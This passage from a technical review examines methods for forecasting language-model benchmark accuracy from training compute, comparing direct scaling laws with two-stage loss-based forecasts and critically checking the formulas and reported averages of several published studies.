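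It is tempting to credit the ceiling for the lower errors overall. The average MAE over the twelve benchmarks drops from 0.0203 to 0.0150. But the team also changed how it fitted the curve. Instead of least squares it used the Huber loss, which penalizes large misses less severely than squaring them does, and it tried a grid of starting values. The seven benchmarks with a ceiling of 1 show what that change does by itself, because their formula is still the basic law:

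| Benchmark (fitted ceiling of 1) | MRE, least squares | MRE, Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.55% | 0.56% |
| ARC-Easy | 2.37% | 1.81% |
| GSM8K | 9.7% | 10.99% |
| LBPP | 13.4% | 6.17% |

Changing the fitting method while keeping the same law removes more than half the error on LBPP. Least squares on a double logarithm gives a lot of influence to noisy scores near zero, which are common on LBPP. All the models score low on this benchmark, so the team lowered its filter for LBPP from 5 points above chance to 2 to keep enough runs for the fit. A developer with a similar benchmark might gain more from trying a second fitting method than from looking for a better formula.

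Krajewski and colleagues recommend checking the fitted ceiling against the number of faulty questions in the benchmark. If reviewers find that 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, a fitted ceiling of 78% is probably an artefact of the fit.

### Predicting an average score

Developers often track a single average over several benchmarks, and the team ran a pilot to see whether the direct law could forecast it. They rescaled scores on ten benchmarks to account for chance, averaged them and fitted the law to the average, again at 20 tokens per parameter. They left out LBPP because it gives a signal only at relatively large scale. The ten also don't include GSM8K. The team included only models that scored at least 5 points above chance on all ten benchmarks.

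The MAE was 0.0030 on the runs in the fit and 0.0116 on the held-out runs, with an MRE of 2.08%. Averaging lowers the error because random errors on separate benchmarks partly cancel. Leaving out GSM8K, which has the largest absolute error of the five benchmarks in the table above, also lowers it. The comparison with the twelve-benchmark MAE of 0.0203 is therefore not quite fair.

There is also no theoretical reason for the average to follow the law. If ten benchmarks each follow it with different constants, their mean generally does not. Krajewski and colleagues say the right formula is unclear and suggest trying a BNSL with several joins next. The average is easier for a developer to forecast but less informative, since a gain in trivia can hide a loss in programming.

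### Several attempts at a programming problem

On HumanEval and LBPP a developer can also buy a higher score after training, by letting the model try each problem several times. The team extended the law to cover pass@k. With plain letters for the four fitted constants, the formula is

ln(−ln Q_k) = a + b × ln C + c × ln k + d × ln C × ln k

where Q_k is the pass rate with k attempts. For any fixed k, this is the direct law again. The straight line has an intercept of a + c × ln k and a slope of b + d × ln k, so the last term lets the benefit of training compute change with the number of attempts. The held-out MAE is 0.028, somewhat worse than for the other forms.

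The paper motivates the formula with two bounds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then

kq × e^(−kq) ≤ pass@k ≤ min(kq, 1)

The printed version has "max" in place of "min", which would make the upper bound useless, since it could never fall below 1. The team then uses the lower bound as the pass rate. This works when kq is small. With ten attempts, the bound is 9.0% and the true pass rate 9.6% when q is 1%, but they are 3.4% and 99.9% when q is 50%.

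The derivation also has a sign error: taking the negative logarithm of the lower bound should give −ln k, but the paper prints +ln k. The final line then splits the logarithm of a sum into separate terms, which is invalid. These mistakes don't affect the measured error, because Krajewski and colleagues simplified the expression further and fitted every constant to the data. But the formula is best treated as an empirical fit, with no more theoretical support than the basic law.

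Even a correct derivation would not let a developer calculate pass@10 from average pass@1 when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its average pass@1 is 50%. If it solved each problem 50% of the time, its average pass@10 would be 99.9%. The actual average is 83%, because all ten attempts at the harder problem fail about a third of the time. The developer therefore needs to measure pass@10 on the smaller models before fitting a curve.

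### The same law on different training text

All these results come from one mixture of training data. To check whether the law depends on that mixture, Krajewski and colleagues repeated part of the study on C4, an older collection of cleaned web pages. They trained models at 44 compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, all with the same recipe and 20 tokens per parameter.

Accuracy rose more than 10 points above chance on eight of the twelve benchmarks, and the law fitted all eight well. The other four included GSM8K, which tests mathematics, and HumanEval and LBPP, which test code. On these three the models stayed at chance, which means they gave almost no correct answers. C4 contains little mathematics or code.

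The C4 repeat supports the shape of the law more than its forecasts. The team had to fit new constants for C4, and a curve fitted to one data mixture doesn't reliably predict accuracy for models trained on another. At 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the main mixture's GSM8K curve gives 39%, while the C4 models could solve hardly any of the problems. The C4 budgets stop at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, where the main study's held-out runs begin, and nobody trained a larger C4 model to test whether its scores would land on the curve.

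## How two-stage forecasts go from compute to loss to accuracy

The direct law uses two numbers from each training run, its compute and its benchmark score. A two-stage forecast adds a proxy loss, which it predicts from compute and then uses to predict the score.

### From small models to a forecast

The developer trains small models of several sizes with one recipe and measures each model's proxy loss L and accuracy Q. For L, some methods use validation loss, the next-token loss on text kept out of training. Others use the negative log-likelihood of the benchmark's correct answers, which falls as the model assigns those answers more probability.

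The first curve predicts the loss, usually with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, or with L(C) = E + k/C^γ if all the runs have the same token-to-parameter ratio. The second is a link function from loss to accuracy, usually a sigmoid:

Q(L) = Q_top − h / (1 + e^(−s(L − L₀)))

Q_top is the accuracy that the curve approaches at low loss. At high loss the curve flattens at Q_top − h, which should be close to chance. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and s sets the curve's steepness. To forecast accuracy, the developer puts the planned N and D into the loss formula and the resulting L into the link function.

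Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, publish both fitted curves for eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Their proxy is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. For ARC-Easy the curves are

L = 0.56 + 79,412/N^0.66 + 3,957.5/D^0.42

Q = 1 − 0.65 / (1 + e^(−4.13(L − 0.74)))

One target model has 6.89 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens. The parameter term is 0.026 and the token term is 0.020, so the predicted loss is 0.606, which the link function converts to a predicted accuracy of 76%. The model scored about 84.5%, roughly 8 points higher.

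Composing the two curves also caps the predicted accuracy at Q(E), because the predicted loss can never fall below E. For ARC-Easy, Q(0.56) is about 79%, so the composed curve could not have predicted this model's accuracy correctly at any size, even though Q_top is 100%. A developer can check for this problem before the large run by computing Q(E) and judging whether it is a believable limit on accuracy.

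### The versions of 2024

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, wanted to forecast small models trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They trained 104 models on three datasets, with 0.011 to 6.9 billion parameters and ratios from 5 to 640. With M for the ratio, their loss formula is

L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) / C^η

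This is the usual formula with α and β set equal and η at half their value. Changing the ratio multiplies the reducible loss by a constant without changing the exponent, which matches the parallel lines that the runs form on logarithmic axes.

Their link function predicts the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 benchmarks:

1 − Q = ε − c × e^(−sL)

This curve has the same shape as the high-loss tail of a sigmoid, where accuracy is just starting to climb. It doesn't level off near a perfect score, so it suits models whose accuracy is still far from perfect.

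Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its value, using fits that took about a twentieth of the model's training compute. Their prediction for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens was off by 3.6%. The 0.05% result was partly luck, since the same method was off by 0.14% and 2.94% on the other two training datasets. Single benchmarks were much harder to predict. With C4 as the training data, the predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 80%, while the average over all 17 benchmarks was off by only 0.14%, so large misses in opposite directions must have cancelled.

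Fitting the link function required models trained with more compute than fitting the loss curve did. The team had fitted the link function to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. Leaving out that model raised the prediction error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model from 0.05% to 10.64%.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge, over a far longer range of compute. The small runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs, and the flagship 405-billion-parameter model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run. At each small budget, the team trained several model sizes to find the best one. It then fitted a linear relation between compute (presumably its logarithm) and the likelihood of the correct answers, and a sigmoid from likelihood to accuracy.

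None of the small models scored high enough to show the top of the sigmoid, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the second fit, even though they used a different data mix and tokenizer. The forecast came out slightly below the flagship's actual score. This is the longest extrapolation among these studies, but Meta reports it for only one benchmark and one final model.

In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used simpler curves, a power law without an irreducible term for validation loss and a straight line from loss to accuracy. They trained 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model, which used about 5 and 10 times the compute of the largest of the 12. Relative errors on six benchmarks were within 5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and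 10% for the 13-billion one.

Chen and colleagues' main argument for a middle step is that runs with equal compute can score differently, while models with similar loss tend to score alike. This argument is weaker when every run uses the same recipe and ratio, as in the Apple study's basic fit. Chen and colleagues also found that a one-step forecast did much worse than their method, but the one-step formula they used, Q = (C/C_M)^α, has no chance level or upper limit, so its poor result is not evidence against the direct law.

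Bhagia and colleagues returned to forecasting single benchmarks and tried to reduce the compute needed for the small models. Their "ladder" has 16 models: four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained at about 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, the openly released OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder, compared with a factor of 6.5 in the Apple team's main test.

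Errors averaged 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter target and 4.2 for the larger one. They were about 2 points or less on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa (questions about everyday social situations), but the ARC-Challenge forecasts missed by more than 10 points for both models. For a later 32-billion-parameter model, the same ladder used 0.45% of the target's compute, and its forecasts were still within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

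On MMLU, cutting the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the smaller target model's compute raised the relative error from 1.3% to about 12%. The team found that, for a fixed amount of ladder compute, making the ladder's models larger helps more than training them for longer.

They also tried a one-step version, which merges the two formulas into one with seven constants and fits it directly to accuracy. The main text reports average errors above 30 points for this version. In the appendix, however, it does worse on only four of the eight benchmarks, so if both are right, a few failed fits must account for most of the average error. In one of them, for the common-sense questions of CommonsenseQA, the predicted score did not depend on model size at all. The merged formula was fitted to only the 16 finished models, while the separate link function was fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies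 of a model saved during training). The experiment is therefore evidence against fitting seven constants to 16 data points, but it did not test a two-constant curve like the direct law.

### Forecasting a mixture of text and code

Developers also want to know how a score will change when they change the training data, but a single average loss can hide the effect. For example, adding more code may lower the loss on code and raise it on ordinary prose, so the average stays the same even though the model's abilities have changed.

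Chen and colleagues handle this by predicting five losses, on mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and general web text. They predict each loss from the total compute, the compute spent on general text and the compute spent on code. A very small neural network then maps the five losses to a benchmark score. They trained models with code shares from 0 to 50% and predicted the scores of larger ones, mostly to within 10%. The exception was TriviaQA, with errors of 20% to 30%. TriviaQA scores jumped from below 12 to above 28 between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the fit included hardly any models in that range.

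On a fixed mixture, the five-loss version did worse than the simple one. The five losses rise and fall together there, so using all of them adds chances for error without adding information. With varied mixtures, the team could use the forecasts to choose data. For models with 1 billion parameters, the predicted best share of code was 1% for RACE, a reading test, and 22% for ARC. The team trained models at both shares, and each beat the six original mixtures on the benchmark its share was chosen for. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also predicts loss from the data mixture, then benchmark score from loss.

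### A 7.4-billion-parameter run in 2026

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues studied models that gain layers partway through training. They used a two-stage forecast to decide how large a run they needed to match the estimated score of OpenAI's GPT-3 13B (2020), which was 0.3852 on CORE, a chance-corrected average over 22 benchmarks.

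For each of 17 benchmarks, they fitted a loss curve, using the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, and a sigmoid that maps this loss to the chance-corrected score. They left out the other five benchmarks, which gave too little signal at small scale. They then multiplied the 17-benchmark average by a fitted constant of 0.869 to get the full CORE score.

The forecast score was 0.3837 for a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, eight times the largest budget in the fit. The finished model scored 0.3865. The error of 0.0028 is about twice the standard deviation of 0.0015 from changing the worked examples in the benchmark prompts.

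This is a good result, given that the loss curves have three constants per benchmark and the team fitted them to just seven models of the growing type. However, errors on separate tasks can cancel in an average, as with Gadre and colleagues' 17 benchmarks, and there was only one held-out run. The answer likelihoods were also a better proxy than validation loss here. Their average was within 0.002 of its forecast, while validation loss was 0.03 lower than predicted.

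### What the middle step adds

Loss can keep improving with compute while accuracy stays at chance. Among Chen and colleagues' 12 small models, those trained with less than about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs did no better than guessing on most benchmarks. Only three models exceeded that budget, so a curve fitted directly to accuracy had three useful points, while all 12 models could contribute to the loss curve. Fitting the link function from loss to accuracy still requires some models that score above chance. Knowing the loss below which accuracy starts to improve doesn't help a developer whose models haven't reached it.

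The models used to fit accuracy to loss need not come from the same runs as those used to fit loss to compute. Meta used Llama 2 models for the accuracy fit. Bhagia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used checkpoints saved partway through training, which take almost no extra compute to produce. Such checkpoints can be used to relate accuracy to loss, but they would distort the fit of loss to compute, because a model halfway through its learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than a finished model trained with the same compute.

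For MMLU questions that ask for the letter of the right option, even the ladder's checkpoints were too weak to use for fitting the link function, so Bhagia and colleagues fitted it to checkpoints of the target models instead. The forecasts were within half a point of the actual accuracy. But they had to wait until the smaller target was about halfway through training and the larger one a quarter of the way, when much of the money had already been spent.

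All this borrowing assumes that different models share one link function. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that pretraining data largely shapes how one loss relates to another, so a link function fitted to models trained on one dataset may not suit a model trained on another.

A middle step also lets a developer find out where a forecast went wrong. Once the target model exists, its actual loss can go into the link function in place of the predicted one. Any remaining error belongs to the link. Bhagia and colleagues did this for their 7-billion-parameter target. All the errors below are relative:

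| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Accuracy from the actual loss | Accuracy from the full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |

On CommonsenseQA, the error came from the loss curve, which predicts loss from compute. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it came from the link function, which converts loss to accuracy, perhaps because accuracy measured on 500 questions is noisy. On ARC-Easy, each part caused about half of the 8-point error.

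Social IQa has the second-smallest forecast error in the table, 2.0%, because the errors in the two stages offset each other. The loss forecast was too high, which lowered the accuracy forecast, and the link function predicted too much accuracy for a given loss, which raised it again. A developer who saw only the 2.0% would trust the method too much. A one-step forecast can also be right by accident, but it has no intermediate loss forecast that a developer could check to find this out.

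This diagnosis comes too late for the run in question, but a developer could do the same with a medium-sized model held out of the fit. As an earlier warning sign, the team suggests measuring how much the loss varies over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the link function's error, but the correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, which had by far the noisiest loss and the largest error.

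### How an error in loss becomes an error in accuracy

The slope of the link function determines how much a wrong loss matters. For the sigmoid above, write p for 1/(1 + e^(−s(L − L₀))), which runs from 0 at low loss to 1 at high loss. A small error ΔL in the loss then changes the accuracy by about

ΔQ ≈ −h × s × p × (1 − p) × ΔL

The product p × (1 − p) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals one quarter.

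For a four-option benchmark with a height h of 0.75 and a steepness s of 10 per unit of loss, the slope at the midpoint, where accuracy is 62.5%, is 0.75 × 10 / 4, or 1.875. If the predicted loss is 0.02 too high there, the predicted accuracy is about 3.8 points too low. When the loss is 0.3 above or below the midpoint, accuracy is about 29% or 96%, and the same error lowers the predicted accuracy by only 0.7 points. At a distance of 0.5, the reduction is 0.1 points.

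Even an excellent loss forecast can leave the accuracy forecast several points off. An error of 0.02 is less than 1% of a validation loss of 2.13. For comparison, Gadre and colleagues predicted loss to within 0.7%, which is a good result.

The curve from loss to accuracy is much steeper for some benchmarks than for others. With the constants that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, a loss error of 0.02 at the curve's midpoint changes predicted accuracy by about 4.7 points on HellaSwag, 1.8 on MMLU and 1.0 on CommonsenseQA. The accuracy forecast for CommonsenseQA was good despite a loss error of 11.7% because its curve is shallow. HellaSwag's curve is steep, but its accuracy forecast was good because its loss forecast was off by only 0.3%.

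Krajewski and colleagues blame this kind of compounding for the weaker results of their two-stage baselines. But errors don't always compound. An error in the loss has less effect on predicted accuracy where the link function is flat, and an error in the link function can cancel it, as on Social IQa.

### Choosing the proxy

A good proxy has to be easy to predict from compute and closely tied to accuracy, and these aims can conflict. The likelihood of the correct answer doesn't account for the wrong answers, but a model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it ranks the correct answer above them. Bhagia and colleagues therefore tried a second proxy, a cross-entropy that compares all the options. The link function had an average relative error of 2.75% when given the actual value of this cross-entropy, compared with 3.6% for the first proxy.

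The full forecasts got worse, missing by more than 5 points on average. The new proxy varies very little. On PIQA, which has two options, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. On ARC-Challenge, an error of 4.7% in the predicted proxy became an error of 19.5% in the predicted accuracy of the larger target model.

Plain validation loss on C4 gave more accurate forecasts than the answer likelihood for both targets, with average errors across the eight benchmarks of about 2 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger. The team still recommends the answer likelihood because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have over 10,000 questions each, compared with between 500 and about 2,400 for the other six. That is a sensible reason, but it rests on two benchmarks. The team also warns that loss on general web text may not track performance on tasks from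 other domains.

It is less clear what to measure for generated answers and code. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a programming problem has many correct answers. A model that gives each token of a 100-token reference solution a probability of 90% would reproduce that solution exactly about 0.003% of the time, but it might often pass the tests with other programs. The likelihood of the reference solution therefore partly measures how much the model's style resembles the reference author's. Mathematics problems have a short final answer, but the model may find it only after writing out the working, so the answer's probability straight after the question can be misleading.

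Chen and colleagues avoided the choice by using validation loss for every task, including TriviaQA and HumanEval. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead ran the model on an expert's worked solution and recorded measures at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, giving 80 possible proxies.

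In their main test, they ranked 18 models on six hard benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. The rank correlation with actual scores was 0.81 for a learned combination of the proxies and 0.36 for loss on general web text. This is strong evidence that generic loss is a poor way to compare models from different families. It is weaker evidence about a ladder of models that share one recipe, where generic loss is less likely to mislead. Ranking models is also easier than predicting their scores.

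No single proxy worked well everywhere. The best of the 80, which Patel and colleagues picked with full knowledge of the results, had an average correlation of only 0.62. A developer would therefore have to choose or combine proxies using benchmarks whose scores they already know, and hope the choice carries over.

Patel and colleagues tested forecasts of actual scores during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The root-mean-square error averaged 2.4 points with their proxies, 5.9 with validation loss and 5.5 with a sigmoid in the logarithm of training steps. All ten benchmarks were multiple choice, and the forecasts extrapolated within a single training run, not from small models to a large one. They did not test forecasts of scores on the hard reasoning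 and programming benchmarks, nor did they test the proxies on open-ended writing or on agents that carry out tasks in many steps.

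## Direct and two-stage forecasts compared on the same models

Studies of direct and two-stage forecasts usually differ in their models, benchmarks and length of extrapolation, so their published errors are weak evidence of which method is better. Krajewski and colleagues tested both methods on the Apple models, with the same cut-off of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs as in their main test.

Their proxy loss was the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer. They tried a linear link function,

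Q = a + b × L

and a logistic one,

Q = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

The table gives averages over benchmarks. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is like the MAE but gives more weight to large errors. Here it measures how closely each method matches the runs used to fit it.

| Method | Held-out MRE | Standard deviation of MRE across benchmarks | Held-out MAE (points) | RMSE on fitted runs (points) |
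|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.96% | 1.20 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| BNSL | 2.71% | 2.57 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Two-stage, linear link | 6.67% | 6.96 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Two-stage, logistic link | 6.35% | 3.28 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

On these numbers, the two-stage forecasts have about three times the error of the direct law. The paper concludes that errors compound from one stage to the next, which makes the forecasts more variable and less accurate. The standard deviations describe how much the error differs between benchmarks, so they don't show the higher variance. Nobody refitted the curves to resampled runs to see how much the forecasts would change.

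### Five benchmarks out of twelve

According to the paper, these averages cover all the benchmarks. But its own results for the twelve benchmarks average 4.72% for the direct law and 4.96% for the BNSL. The smaller figures match just five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | MRE, direct law | MRE, BNSL | Average rise of the curve (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2.37% | 7.00% | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.30% | 2.86% | 6.2 |
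| SciQ | 0.55% | 0.49% | 1.8 |
| PIQA | 1.86% | 1.06% | 2.5 |
| HellaSwag | 3.74% | 2.15% | 5.5 |
| Mean | 1.964% | 2.712% | 4.0 |

The five values in the direct-law column add up to 9.82, so their mean is 1.964. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 5.77, and dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.201. The same steps give a mean of 2.712 and a standard deviation of 2.569 for the BNSL. The published values are 1.963 and 1.201 for the direct law, and 2.713 and 2.569 for the BNSL. All four agree with these results to within rounding, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

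The team used the length-adjusted score for the same five benchmarks. An appendix on proxy losses covers these five plus MMLU, which is not among the twelve. The two-stage averages therefore almost certainly cover these five.

The comparison covers only five benchmarks, none of which requires generating an answer or writing code, so it doesn't show which method would forecast GSM8K or HumanEval better. The seven omitted benchmarks are also harder to forecast. The direct law's average MRE on them is 6.68%, about the same as the two-stage averages on the easier five.

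With only five benchmarks, a single one can change the ranking. Excluding ARC-Easy reverses the order of the direct law and the BNSL, whose average MREs become 1.86% and 1.64%. The linear link's average also depends heavily on one or two large errors, whereas the logistic link's errors vary less across benchmarks. Given the linear link's mean and standard deviation, at least one benchmark must have an MRE above 12%, and the four with the lowest errors must average 5.2% or less.

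### Worse than predicting no improvement

As before, the last column of the table above is roughly the error from predicting no improvement beyond the cut-off. It averages 4.0 points, which is an MRE of about 5.6%. Both two-stage forecasts did slightly worse than this.

The estimate is rough because it relies on the fitted curves, not the observed scores. Still, any useful forecasting method should easily beat a guess of no change over such a short extrapolation. The two-stage ladder of Bhagia and colleagues missed badly on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, but it did well on HellaSwag and PIQA over a much longer extrapolation. A failure this bad at 6.5 times the compute suggests a problem with how the Apple team set up its baselines.

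The results on the fitted runs support this suspicion, because the two-stage methods were already less accurate than the direct curves before any extrapolation. Their average error on these runs is 1.7 points for the logistic version and 2.3 for the linear version, compared with 1.1 for the direct law and 0.7 for the BNSL. Krajewski and colleagues, however, write that two-stage models often fit the known runs better than the direct curves and then extrapolate worse. That may be true of individual benchmarks, but not of the averages. On ARC-Challenge, for example, they report that the logistic version fits better than the BNSL.

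The link function is probably not the main cause. In a separate analysis, the team fitted logistic curves mapping several measured proxies to accuracy. The RMSE over the five benchmarks averages about 0.9 points with the log-likelihood of the correct answer and about 1.1 points with the length-normalized log-likelihood. If those fits used similar runs, much of the logistic version's 1.7-point error must come from the first stage, which predicts the loss from compute.

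### The missing first-stage formula

The paper doesn't give the formula for that first stage, but it says the team fitted the linear version by least squares because the solution has a closed form, meaning the constants can be calculated directly without a search. A straight line relating log compute to either loss or the logarithm of loss has such a solution, but a loss curve with an unknown irreducible term, L = E + k/C^γ, does not.

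If the team did use a straight line, its predicted loss would keep falling at large budgets where the real loss starts to level off, so the accuracy forecasts would tend to be too high. This is an inference from one sentence about fitting, and it may not apply to the logistic version.

Some earlier two-stage methods also used simple first stages, including Meta's and that of Chen, Huang and colleagues. But Krajewski and colleagues cite the more elaborate ladder of Bhagia and colleagues as a model for their baselines. Unlike Bhagia and colleagues, they describe no intermediate checkpoints and use the compute budget as the only input. Their result therefore doesn't show that the direct law beats the best published two-stage method.

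They also concluded that the choice of proxy hardly matters, because nearly all the candidates, including validation losses on several datasets, predicted accuracy about equally well. This evidence is also incomplete, since it tests only the link function, and Bhagia and colleagues had already found that a proxy with a better link to accuracy can give worse full forecasts. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) adds that realistic changes to the pretraining or validation data can change the relationship between proxy and accuracy so much that the original formula no longer fits.

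Apple has released the losses, the benchmark scores and its code for fitting the scaling laws. Another team could use them to repeat the comparison with a loss curve that levels off, without training new models.

### Moving the cut-off

Krajewski and colleagues also ran the moving cut-off test on the two-stage versions. They tried cut-offs between 6 × 10¹⁹ and 5 × 10²² FLOPs and used logistic regression to estimate where each method's chance of success, defined as an MRE below 10%, passes 50%.

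The two-stage versions needed a much higher cut-off than the direct law and the BNSL. This matters because a developer wants to spend as little as possible on small models.

The lowest cut-off is a hard test because it leaves at most 22 runs at 20 tokens per parameter for the fit, and the largest held-out run used about 630 times as much compute as the cut-off. Raising the cut-off adds runs to the fit and also shortens the extrapolation, so the test doesn't show which of the two a method needed. Neighbouring cut-offs share most of their runs, so success at many consecutive cut-offs is weaker evidence than it looks. At the top of the range, no runs are left to predict, because the largest run used only 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs.

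A 10% limit on MRE is also generous on benchmarks with high scores. At the main cut-off of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a forecast of no improvement would meet this limit on four of the five benchmarks compared, failing only on ARC-Challenge, with an MRE of about 11%. If the baselines have a poor first stage, moving the cut-off doesn't fix it.

### How a two-stage forecast becomes the direct law

The two methods are closer mathematically than their names suggest. Suppose the loss follows a power law in compute plus a constant:

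L = E + k / C^γ

Suppose also that the chance-corrected accuracy is exponential in the loss:

Q' = e^(−s(L − L₁))

Here s sets how quickly accuracy changes with loss, and L₁ is the loss at which Q' would reach 1. Taking the negative logarithm of the link gives −ln Q' = s(L − L₁). Putting the loss formula in place of L gives

−ln Q' = (s × k) / C^γ + s(E − L₁)

This is the direct law with a ceiling, where A is s × k, the exponent α is γ, and the added constant is s(E − L₁). If L₁ equals E, the constant is zero, which gives the basic direct law. If L₁ is below E, the formula predicts less than a perfect score even with unlimited compute. If L₁ is above E, the formula eventually predicts scores above 100%, so the exponential link must fail before the loss reaches E.

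For example, with γ = 0.18, s = 1.7, L₁ = E and a reducible loss of 0.60 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the two-stage method gives reducible losses of 0.40 at 10²¹ FLOPs and 0.26 at 10²². Multiplying these three losses by s gives values for −ln Q' of 1.02, 0.67 and 0.45, while the direct law for ARC-Easy gives 1.03, 0.67 and 0.44. The two methods' accuracy forecasts are therefore almost identical.

Gadre and colleagues had already used a method of this form in 2024, with the link 1 − Q = ε − c × e^(−sL). If 1 − ε is the chance level, accuracy above chance is c × e^(−sL), an exponential link. Combining this link with their loss formula at a fixed token-to-parameter ratio gives the direct law with a ceiling.

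The same substitution works when parameters (N) and tokens (D) are separate inputs. It turns Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula into the four-constant Apple formula, −ln Q' = A/N^α + B/D^β, again with a ceiling added.

The version with a ceiling, which can be derived by combining two stages, is also the most accurate method in the Apple study. Its average held-out MRE on the five benchmarks compared is 0.98%, half that of the basic law, though some of this improvement comes from the change of fitting method.

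### What the linear baseline was testing

With a linear link, the combined formula is

Q = (a + b × E) + b × k / C^γ

Since accuracy rises as loss falls, b is negative. The formula is the plain power law for accuracy, which Krajewski and colleagues had already rejected for direct forecasts. Predicting loss first doesn't change the shape, because if the first stage is a straight line in log compute, the combined forecast is too.

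The linear baseline's poor result is therefore good evidence against a linear link. It says little about whether to predict a loss first.

The logistic baseline is harder to dismiss because its link can follow an S-shape. It has four constants in addition to those of the loss curve, so it can match the known runs closely, but small errors in the data can also move the top of the curve. On ARC-Challenge, even the largest models score only a little above 50%, so the runs contain hardly any information about where accuracy levels off.

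### Where the methods really differ

Choosing a link function is one real difference. An exponential link to a single shared validation loss would force every benchmark to have the same exponent, because α would always equal γ. The exponents in the Apple table, read as explained earlier, range from about 0.13 on WebQS to 0.37 on GSM8K. One shared loss with an exponential link therefore can't reproduce all twelve curves. A developer could use a separate loss for each benchmark, or a more flexible link such as

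−ln Q' = s(L − E)^p

which makes α equal to p × γ. If γ is 0.18, GSM8K needs a p of about 2. The direct law avoids this choice by fitting α to each benchmark's scores.

The two methods also fit their constants to different data. Only a two-stage fit can use the losses of models that still score at chance, but this advantage hardly matters on the five benchmarks compared, because accuracy rises above chance at low compute. According to the fitted curves, models exceed chance by 5 points from about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs or less on four of the benchmarks, and from about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ on ARC-Challenge.

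Finally, the fits minimize different errors. The first stage minimizes errors in loss, regardless of how much each one affects accuracy. The second minimizes errors in accuracy given the true loss. Neither minimizes the error of the combined forecast. Fitting the same combined formula to accuracy in one step would give an equal or lower squared error on the known runs. But a one-step fit loses the information in the losses, and a closer fit may not extrapolate better. For example, the BNSL fits the known runs more closely than the direct law but has a higher average error on the held-out ones.

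### Are compounding errors to blame?

A steep link function magnifies errors in the predicted loss, but that alone can't explain a gap this large. A two-stage forecast with an exponential link has the same formula as a direct forecast with a ceiling, so any difference between them must come from how the constants were estimated.

Putting the held-out models' actual losses into the link function, as Bhagia and colleagues did for their target model, would show which stage caused the error. Krajewski and colleagues don't report this test.

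On HellaSwag, the team's logistic curve from measured log-likelihood to accuracy has an RMSE of about 0.2 points, while the direct law missed the held-out models by 3.0 points. A two-stage forecast with a good loss curve might well beat the direct law there, but the loss forecast would have to be very accurate because the logistic curve is steep.

If the first stage is the problem, the obvious fix is a better loss curve. Removing the stage would also work, but that wouldn't show that two-stage forecasts are inherently worse than direct ones.

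### Eighteen times further along one training run

Patel and colleagues provide a second comparison, with three forecasts made along the training run of a single model, OLMo-3-7B. The first used validation loss and an exponential link, like that of Gadre and colleagues. The second was a direct forecast, without an intermediate loss, that used a sigmoid in the logarithm of training steps. The third used a power law in one of their token-level proxies.

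The table gives the errors in percentage points. BoolQ, which has not come up before, consists of yes-or-no questions about a short text.

| Benchmark | Token-level proxy | Validation loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
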